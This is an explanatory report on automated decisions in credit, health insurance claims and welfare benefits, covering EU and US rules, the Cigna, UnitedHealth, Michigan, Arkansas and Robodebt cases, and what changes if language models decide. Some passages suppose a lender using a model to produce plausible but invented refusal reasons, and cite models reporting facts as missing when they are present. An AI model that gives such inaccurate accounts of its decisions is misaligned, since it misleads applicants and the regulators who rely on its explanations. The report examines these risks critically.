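The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and the organizations using them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. It specifies the minimum contents of logs for some biometric systems but not for systems used in credit, insurance or benefits decisions. A bank could therefore comply with a log that has too little detail to replay a decision, or delete the log after six months, before an applicant complains. Other laws may require the bank to keep more.

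The act also requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it. The organization using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act does not require them to decide each case again from the documents.

*Article 86* gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a decision taken "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even if a human made the final decision, so Reed could use it whether or not the official had reviewed the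 file properly. The article does not contain the Court's words "actually applied", but a false explanation could hardly be the "meaningful" one it requires.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them.

| Rules | When they apply |
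|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Now |
| AI Act duties on logs and human oversight for credit, insurance and benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | August 2, 2026 on paper, but probably December 2, 2027 in practice |
| High-risk systems for public authorities already in use or on the market before December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
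| Other high-risk systems already in use or on the market before December 2, 2027 | Only if the design changes significantly after that date |

The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which could have made compliance much more expensive. They were therefore more receptive to the cost argument than the Court was.

It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect, because the amended Article 113 postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk but does not mention that right. Someone refused credit today could argue that the right already applies. The lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect, which seems the stronger argument.

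The exemption for older private systems could last a long time. If a supplier sells one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption seems to cover Article 86 too. A supplier that replaces the language model inside a credit product might lose the exemption, but the regulation does not specify whether such a replacement counts as a significant change.

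In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate package that would amend the GDPR, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026*. Both court rulings interpret the GDPR as it stood before any change.

### Compared with an American notice of refusal

An applicant can learn more from an explanation that follows the Court's suggestion than from the American list of principal reasons. When the credit card lender refused Reed, its letter could list only card use and the average age of accounts. A European lender using the same scorecard could add that Reed would have scored 100 with average card use, still 10 points short, but would have passed with averages for both factors. Reed would then know that paying down a card would not be enough.

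The American rule covers more people who are refused credit, because lenders must give reasons, or offer to give them, even when a loan officer made the decision. In Europe, applicants have to ask for the explanation, and the GDPR right to an account of the logic may not apply if a person made the decision.

Both the American and European systems require true reasons, but a lender using a language model could appear to satisfy either with plausible text. It could fill an American notice with four standard reasons that often matter in lending. A European account of "procedure and principles" would be even easier to invent, because general statements about income and affordability are hard to disprove.

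Inventing a claim that savings of €2,400 would have led to an approval is much riskier than inventing a vaguer explanation, because an authority with access to the model can test the claim. The Court allows lenders to explain a refusal by saying what would have changed the decision but does not require it, so a lender that does not know why its model refused someone may prefer to send a vaguer explanation.

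## Insurance claims, from coded checks to AI review

American health insurers settle most claims without anyone reading a medical record. A clinic sends a claim consisting mostly of codes for procedures, such as a blood test, and for the diagnoses that are supposed to justify them. The insurer's software, called a rule engine, checks these codes against its payment rules and attaches a standard denial code if the claim fails. All insurers use the same published list of denial codes in their electronic replies, so a billing clerk can interpret a refusal from any of them.

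### One claim and its denial code

Suppose a scan shows that Dana Reed has osteoporosis, and the doctor orders a vitamin D test. Reed also mentioned feeling tired, and the clinic enters fatigue as the only diagnosis on the claim. Reed's insurer pays for the test only if the claim includes a diagnosis from an approved list, which covers osteoporosis but not fatigue.

| Check | What the software compares | Result | Denial code for a failure |
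|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Date of the test and dates of Reed's policy | Pass | 27, coverage had ended |
| Duplicates | This claim and earlier claims | Pass | 18, exact duplicate |
| Procedure pairs | The test and other procedures already processed | Pass | 97, another payment already includes this service |
| Diagnosis | Vitamin D test (82306) and fatigue (R53.83) | Fail | 11, diagnosis inconsistent with procedure |

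Code 11 directs the clerk to a single pair of codes. The clerk can look at Reed's record, replace the fatigue code with the one for osteoporosis and resubmit the claim. If the insurer had left osteoporosis off its list by mistake, an auditor could search for every claim that failed on the same pair.

Reed learns less than the clerk. Federal rules for most private health plans require the notice to include the denial code and its meaning, but the meaning of code 11 does not tell Reed which diagnoses the insurer accepts. Most explanations of denials are vague, according to the introduction to a PBS News Hour report by Ali Rogin.

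### When a language model reads the record

Some claims depend on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needed the care. Codes are often not enough to decide this, so a nurse or doctor at the insurer reads the record and compares it with a written coverage policy. Insurers ask many of the same questions before treatment, during prior authorization.

Suppose Reed's insurer gives this work to a language model, along with a 60-page record and a policy that covers the test for people with osteoporosis. The model could find the scan on page 41 and approve the claim despite the wrong code, so no one would have to correct it. It could also deny the claim and state that the record contains no condition the policy covers.

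When a model refuses a claim because something is missing from a 60-page file, a reviewer has to read the whole file to check the refusal, whereas an approval that cites page 41 takes seconds to check. Many refusals for lack of medical necessity are probably based on something reported missing. In Rastogi's quiz experiment, models often reported a fact as missing when it was there. An insurer should measure how often this happens with medical records before relying on such refusals.

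The insurer would still have to put a standard code on its reply, most likely 50, for a service it does not consider medically necessary. A doctor's refusal would probably get the same code, so a regulator who looked only at the codes would not notice that a language model had taken over reviewing claims. A code 11 refusal can be traced to one entry in a list, whereas two claims that a model refuses under code 50 may have nothing in common.

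### Cigna's PxDx

The two best-known disputes over "AI denials" do not involve language models. Cigna's PxDx software (short for "procedure to diagnosis") resembles the last check in Reed's table. It flags mismatches between a diagnosis and the tests Cigna accepts for it, and company doctors then sign off on the denials in batches, according to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). The tests typically cost a few hundred dollars each.

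That account comes from an investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company added that the review happens only after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim, and that the process "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a definition of an algorithm as a set of rules applied to data for a certain purpose. Matching pairs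 of codes fits that definition, though it is not what most people now mean by AI.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors control PxDx. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected the argument that software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling allowed part of the case to continue but did not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

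Drozd also found that three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that the software had not denied their claims. Hilton reports that the three had no evidence to the contrary. They apparently could not tell from their denials which process Cigna had used. Patients would likewise be unable to tell whether an insurer had used a language model unless the insurer disclosed it.

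Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August. The two sides are sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed giving the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026 to seek permission to represent other affected patients. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

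### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need nursing and rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares the patient with a database of about six million others. The disputed cases concern Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled people.

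The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care. The lawsuit alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. Potter also cites internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the tool. They set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

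UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a way to help families and staff plan for a patient's discharge. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physician medical directors, who the company says decide without relying on the tool's forecast.

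The forecast could still affect who loses coverage, even if this account is accurate. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use it to help set dates for reviewing a patient's stay. If the forecast is 17 days, a coordinator might refer the case to a doctor on day 17 instead of day 30. The doctor could then apply Medicare's criteria independently and deny further care, but without the forecast, the doctor might not have reviewed the case that day.

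A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using the contractor naviHealth and the software nH Predict in 2019. Because the company began using both at the same time, the increase does not show how much the software contributed.

Federal Medicare law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court therefore has to determine who made them, which it can do without judging how good the forecasts were.

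### What a court can make an insurer disclose

That distinction shaped the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued March 9. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. It must also identify the developers and provide records from its AI Review Board and from government investigations of the tool.

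But the company can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs may learn what managers intended and how staff used the forecasts, but they will not be able to recalculate Lokken's forecast.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the ruling's principles to apply to other types of insurance (*Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims*, 2026). If a language model had refused the claims, the most important document would probably be the prompt. It might contain the insurer's medical guidelines, which UnitedHealth can withhold, and an instruction to refuse whenever a record is unclear, which would help show how the system works. An expert would also need the prompt to rerun a refused claim.

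These cases move slowly. UnitedHealth got a 30-day extension because its records covered nearly a decade, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class, and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027.

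Since their original 2023 complaint, the plaintiffs have also argued that customers overpaid for plans that lacked the promised review. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they object to UnitedHealth's late attempt to answer this claim with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally protects prices a company has filed with a regulator. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

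### WISeR and Project Nemo

It is harder to find an American insurer that publicly describes using a language model to read records and decide claims. Insurers tend to say they use "AI" without specifying what kind, and KFF notes that information about how these tools work is limited.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorization for few services. Under the WISeR pilot, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has used technology companies since January 2026 to review requests for selected services in six states. CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. However, CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any denial.

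Some of the companies may well use language models to read the records, but the pilot's use of the term "AI" does not establish this. KFF reports that attempts to obtain information about the tools have led to litigation. This is a poor starting point for overseeing a public program, because patients cannot work out which tests of the software to ask for without knowing what kind it is.

Allianz Australia has given a clearer description of Project Nemo, which it launched in 2025 to process claims under A$500 for food spoiled in power outages. Allianz calls it agentic AI, which suggests that it uses language models. One of its seven agents plans the process, and five others handle data security, coverage, weather records, signs of fraud and the payment. The last writes a summary for an employee, who makes the final decision. Allianz says the agents finish in under five minutes.

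This is a sensible place to start because an employee can compare the date and address with weather records, and a wrong refusal costs the customer less than A$500. The employee would learn more from those records than from the audit agent's summary, which could repeat another agent's mistake. A medical claim rarely depends on so few facts, and an error could leave the patient without care for months.

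According to KFF, clinicians also use generative AI to write appointment summaries, which go into the patient's electronic record, and such records can help a clinic bill at higher rates. If a summary wrongly gives fatigue as the reason for Reed's vitamin D test, an insurer's model could read the record correctly and still refuse the claim. A reviewer would have to check the scan or ask the doctor to find the mistake.

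### Laws that require a person to decide

By May 2026, Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Existing federal rules vary by type of insurance:

- Medicare Advantage insurers cannot decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any such denial.
- In Medicaid managed care, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make denials. The rules do not mention AI.
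- Private employers' plans must give each claim a "full and fair" review. The Department of Labor has not explained what this means for AI.

The Department of Labor has nevertheless acted against bulk denials. KFF describes the department's case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims automatically, without assessing whether each was medically necessary. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients. The case did not necessarily involve AI, so the same argument could apply to a rule engine or a language model.

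States have gone further. California's SB 1120 prohibits AI tools from deciding medical necessity, as Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024), in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, explain, though insurers can use them elsewhere in the review. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage or payment decisions this year. Six of them deal with the review of care:

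| State | Takes effect | Who decides | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Licensed physician or health professional makes medical necessity denials | Annual reports on AI-aided denials |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Written explanation naming the criteria used |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | Insurer must consider the patient's own history | AI disclosure and annual certification |
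| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Qualified professional reviews medical necessity denials first | Periodic accuracy audits |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | Licensed provider reviews and approves denials | No duty to tell patients or providers about AI |
| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Reviewer uses independent medical judgment | AI disclosure and public denial statistics |

PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) reports that the duty is missing in Georgia. Illinois, the seventh state, will require human review from 2028 before an insurer "downcodes" a claim, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one billed.

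A law's definitions could determine whether it covers older software. California's law applies to "artificial intelligence, algorithms, and other software tools", a phrase that should cover a table of code pairs. Nebraska's law covers decisions based solely on an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm", as quoted by Mondaq. That wording would clearly cover a language model, but Cigna could argue that it excludes PxDx.

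Most of these laws also apply only to decisions about medical necessity. KFF notes that they may not cover administrative refusals, such as those made because a plan excludes a service. They also leave out many employees, because most workers with employer coverage are in plans where the employer pays for care itself, and federal law generally exempts those employers from state insurance rules.

A human reviewer may also add very little. A doctor who reads a language model's one-page summary and clicks "deny" might satisfy a law that requires a professional to make the decision. Drozd's ruling suggests that a court could reject such a review, but it interpreted the promises in Cigna's plans, not one of these laws. Iowa's requirement to name the criteria used comes closest to the American rule on credit refusals. The requirement would help more if the insurer also had to identify the pages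 of the record that its reviewer had read.

The 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state insurance regulators, is broader. It covers claims, pricing and other decisions in every type of state-regulated insurance, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. It states that existing law applies to AI-supported decisions and that regulators can ask how an insurer developed, tested and used a system, even if a supplier built it. Regulators have to ask, but they could use this to obtain error rates that a patient would never see.

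The federal government may try to override some state laws. A December 2025 executive order called for challenges to those that conflict with federal AI policy, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force for this purpose, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override state law by itself. Congress could, and the administration has asked it to, though the administration's proposal would leave states some power to protect consumers.

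### How many wrong denials appeals can find

In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions and denied 3.2 million requests, according to figures collected by Potter. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the denials, or roughly 384,000. They won more than 80% of these appeals, so insurers reversed at least 307,000 decisions.

The 80% figure covers only denials that were appealed, so it is not the error rate for all denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some win because they supply a document that was missing the first time. The "90% error rate" that critics attribute to nH Predict has the same weakness. According to the lawsuit, the company reversed 90% of the denials that were appealed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

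Nobody knows how many of the other 2.8 million Medicare Advantage denials were wrong. The table counts every reversed denial as an error and shows how much depends on that number.

| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Wrong denials never corrected | Share of all wrong denials that appeals found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 141,000 | 69% |
| 20% | 563,000 | 35% |
| 80% | 2,253,000 | 12% |

An insurer could narrow this range by having independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials. If they found 80 errors in 400 cases, the true share of wrong denials in that group would probably be between 16% and 24%. Public denial statistics like Utah's can show sudden increases in denials, but not how many denials were wrong.

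Low appeal rates do less damage when a rule engine made the mistake. Customers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million insurance denials in 2021, according to federal data cited in Rogin's report. If a faulty code pair causes 1,000 wrong denials and each patient has a 0.2% chance of appealing, there is an 86% chance that at least one will appeal. If the insurer investigates that appeal properly, it can correct its list of code pairs and pay all 1,000 claims.

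If a language model makes 1,000 unrelated mistakes while reading records, two patients appeal on average, and correcting their cases leaves the other 998 uncorrected. Some of a model's mistakes may share a cause, such as a poorly scanned form, but the insurer would need further tests to find it. An insurer that replaces coded checks with a language model therefore needs to sample its own denials more than before.

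### Patients who use AI to appeal

Appeals may become more common because patients can now use AI too. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents it as a way to fight insurers that use AI to deny care. KFF describes tools, some free, that draft an appeal letter from a patient's medical information, plan documents and clinical guidelines. If patients had appealed 24% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 instead of 12%, insurers would have had to reconsider another 384,000. The success rate might have fallen as people with weaker cases appealed, but the additional appeals would probably have exposed many more wrong denials.

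A language model that drafts these letters may cite a guideline that does not exist or misstate the patient's history, so the patient or doctor should check the letter before sending it. Health privacy law covers insurers and clinics but generally not the technology companies that offer such tools. In a KFF poll, 77% of the public said they were concerned about the privacy of health information given to AI tools.

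The quality of an appeal also depends on the denial notice. If Reed's notice states only that the test was not medically necessary, a language model has to guess what the insurer objected to, and Geng and colleagues found that models were poor at inferring the reasons behind another system's decision. Reed may not need an AI tool if the notice states that the insurer found no evidence of osteoporosis, because he can respond by sending the scan.

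## Benefit rule engines that went wrong in Michigan, Arkansas and Australia

Three large failures in public benefits show that readable rules do not guarantee oversight. Starting in 2013, agencies used explicit rules to accuse people of fraud (Michigan), cut their home care (Arkansas) or bill them for welfare debts they did not owe (Australia). Stopping the software took from almost two years in Michigan to more than four in Australia, and compensation took much longer.

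### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with their employers' wage records and sent a questionnaire to people whose figures did not match. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by people the agency accused, describes what happened next.

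Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS had no way of assessing. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by mail. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded a finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when claimants indicated that they had not meant to give false information.

The software then sent two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but neither explained why it thought the claimant had lied. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for the overpayment, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. It could then take the person's tax refunds, and the agency could later take part of their wages.

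Patti Jo Cahoo got a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. The agency had posted the questionnaire to her online account about ten months after her benefits ended. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

Some of the mismatches were false. An earlier opinion in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, describes an "income-spreading" formula that divided a person's wages for a quarter evenly over its weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the formula would assign them $500 in each of the 13 weeks. It would look as if they had hidden wages for the eight weeks in which they earned nothing.

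A consulting firm had recommended spreading income when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. It had also recommended that an examiner review the software's decisions and that the questionnaire explain the accusation. The agency let the software decide alone, and it left out of its new questionnaire the old form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

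Lawyers for claimants noticed the pattern first. Steve Gray, who ran a legal aid project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that fraud cases had jumped around the time the new system began. In August 2015, about 22 months after the system began, the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions.

A first review of Michigan unemployment fraud cases found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). In the final results, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 unappealed findings that the computer had referred to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

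In most of the reversed cases, people did owe money because they had been overpaid, but they had not meant to cheat. The penalty was usually much larger than the overpayment, so most of the bill depended on intent.

The 44% figure is a reason for caution about relying on human reviewers. The investigators may have received harder cases, but staff may also have applied the same rules as the software and so made the same mistakes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in this group up to May 2017 to the averaging of quarterly wages.

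An appeal did not always stop collection either. Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, and the agency still took his tax refund six months later. It withdrew the accusation in September 2015 and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that he and others could sue the state for damages.

The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million to settle Bauserman's lawsuit (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Only a little over 3,000 people shared that settlement. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not personally liable, because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*,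 2023). The state replaced the old system on November 9, 2026 (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026).

### Arkansas's home-care hours

Before 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to set how many hours of paid help a disabled person on Medicaid received at home. The state then switched to a method called Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse entered the answers to a standard assessment, software sorted the person into a group, and the group determined the hours.

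Bradley Ledgerwood's hours fell from 56 a week to 32 even though his condition had not changed, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). He and other plaintiffs told the state courts that their hours had fallen by 43% on average (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017)).

Some of the cuts were mistakes, though a cut like this could also be a policy choice. Brant Fries, who led the method's development, testified about how it worked in October 2016, in a separate federal lawsuit. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), an article by the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, cites this testimony. The Verge reported in 2018 that the litigation had exposed two errors. A software vendor had used a version of the method that ignored problems caused by diabetes. The software also handled cerebral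 palsy incorrectly, which changed the hours of hundreds of people, mostly reducing them.

An expert with the published method and the code could find both errors, but Ledgerwood's family could see only that the number had dropped. A nurse who had entered every answer correctly would have had no reason to suspect the code.

The plaintiffs won in state court on a different ground. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state had not explained the nature and significance of the change in its public notice. He barred the state from using the method for any beneficiary until it had properly adopted a rule, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. This single ruling covered everyone on the program, about 8,800 people.

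After losing in court, the state soon adopted an emergency rule and kept using the method. Griffen found the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned that finding in 2019 (Arkansas Online's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*). The state could not return to relying on nurses' judgment because the federal Medicaid agency refused to approve a "subjective methodology" (Arkansas Online's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*). The refusal is understandable, since two nurses might give the same person different hours, but it meant the state could only choose between formulas.

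The next formula, which the state used from 2019, classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care. The advocates' account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, adds that the cuts took effect before many of them could appeal. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over these cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

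### Robodebt and averaged income

Like Michigan's system, Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly spread income evenly, but over a whole year. Welfare payments there depend on income in each two-week period, while the tax office's records gave annual totals. The government divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in 10 fortnights of full-time work and claimed benefits for the other 16, when they had no income. The student owes nothing, but averaging the earnings over all 26 fortnights gives an income of A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200 (an invented rule), the student appears to have been overpaid A$150 in each of the 16 fortnights and gets a bill for A$2,400.

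People could avoid averaging by sending in old pay records, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year and many no longer had the records. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed the scheme for the official inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings, which is especially unrealistic for students because the tax year and the academic year do not match.

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

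The flaw was easy to find. Whiteford warned about it in 2017, and the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's report. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but their decisions were private and settled only the individual case. An appeal could have produced a public ruling, but the government did not appeal.

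The government also had legal warnings. In 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with the law. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, and the department left that advice in draft. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

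*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface (quoted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). Her report also criticized two oversight bodies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

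In 2020 the government announced refunds on about 470,000 debts. A court approved a further settlement in June 2026, and the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people are due compensation under this settlement (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

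### Citron's argument that programmers change the law

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) described this kind of failure years earlier. American agencies usually make general rules after asking for public comment, and decide individual cases after giving the person notice and a chance to be heard. Citron argued that automated systems do both jobs at once without the safeguards of either. Programmers often change a rule's meaning when they turn it into code, and the altered rule then applies to everyone without public comment.

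Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that did not exist in law. Another denied it to pregnant women for not being "in an approved facility". Other rules gave benefits to ineligible people, such as food stamps to college students who did not work the required hours.

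The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and benefit calculations. One family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Caseworkers entered false data to get around known faults, and the official instructions for these workarounds filled 5,943 pages. A newspaper reported on the cancer rule in May 2005, and the state corrected it in March 2007.

Caseworkers reviewed and finalized the system's decisions, but Citron doubts this helped much, because people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Hearings are also a weak check, because an expert who can decipher the code costs too much for one claimant's case, even though proving a rule wrong could help thousands of others.

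Citron acknowledges that Colorado was a worst case. Her argument applies better to Arkansas's coding errors than to Michigan or Australia, where officials chose the rules that caused most of the harm. In Michigan, a software company wrote the code but the agency controlled the rules. A test comparing the code with agency policy would have caught Colorado's cancer rule, but MiDAS would probably have passed because Michigan's policy was to treat a failure to respond as fraud.

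### Which agencies could correct every case

Once someone had found a bad rule, correcting every affected case was much easier in some places than in others.

| System | Main source of error | What hid or prolonged it | Correction of past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | The agency's own rules | Unclear notices that many people never saw | Staff reviewed 62,784 cases by August 2017 |
| Arkansas | Code that departed from the published method | Poor public notice and code that patients could not check | The ban covered everyone, but could not restore missed care |
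| Australia | An unlawful way of calculating income | Private tribunal rulings and legal advice that officials did not follow | The government refunded averaged debts as a group |
| Colorado | Programmers' mistakes | No audit trail and vague notices | Programmers fixed rules one by one, some after years |

Australia came closest to correcting every case at once. Anyone could prove the error with a year of pay records and a calculator, and once the government accepted that averaging alone could not justify a debt, it could refund the money without working out each person's true income. The four-year delay is harder to excuse because the error was so simple to prove and correct.

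Michigan could stop the automatic decisions for everyone and identify the people affected because MiDAS kept a record of each step. When the software changed a case's status, it entered the word "batch". This record was more reliable than the memory of one agency witness, who attributed the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk to an examiner. "Batch" appeared beside the changes, which were made seconds apart and outside office hours.

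Correcting the findings still took two years. MiDAS had never collected the facts needed to judge intent. Replacing an averaged wage with weekly figures required employers' help, and they often did not give it. A decision trace can show which cases relied on a bad rule, but the agency may need new evidence to decide them properly.

Colorado's system could not show which information had determined a person's benefits, or list the people it had refused. An official who learned that the cancer rule was wrong could correct it for future patients but could not identify those it had already harmed.

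### If a language model had made these decisions

None of these agencies used a language model, so any comparison with one rests on reasoning rather than evidence. A language model would have made some of the mistakes easier to avoid. It could have read a Michigan claimant's explanation that a wrong figure was a slip, which MiDAS could not take into account. It could have identified from a student's pay records that the work was seasonal. In Arkansas, it might have flagged that Ledgerwood's hours were about to fall by 43% although his medical notes described no improvement.

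These advantages depend on the instructions and evidence the model is given. If Michigan had told a model to treat silence as fraud, a model that followed the instruction would have produced the same accusations. If Australia had given a model only annual incomes, it could not have determined when each person worked.

Proving an error would probably have been harder with a language model. MiDAS treated an unanswered form as a sign of dishonesty, which a judge can see is weak evidence. A language model might have generated a persuasive accusation against the same claimant, citing inconsistent dates and a late reply. The claimant would have had to answer each point, even though those points might not have produced the decision.

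The largest difference is in errors that vary from case to case. If a model had decided the 40,195 cases that MiDAS decided alone and had wrongly found fraud in 10% of them, it would have falsely accused about 4,000 people, far fewer than the roughly 34,000 under MiDAS. But no rule would have identified those 4,000, so the agency would have had to review every case to find them. At the pace its staff worked in early 2017 (14,454 cases in about four months), that would have taken around 11 months.

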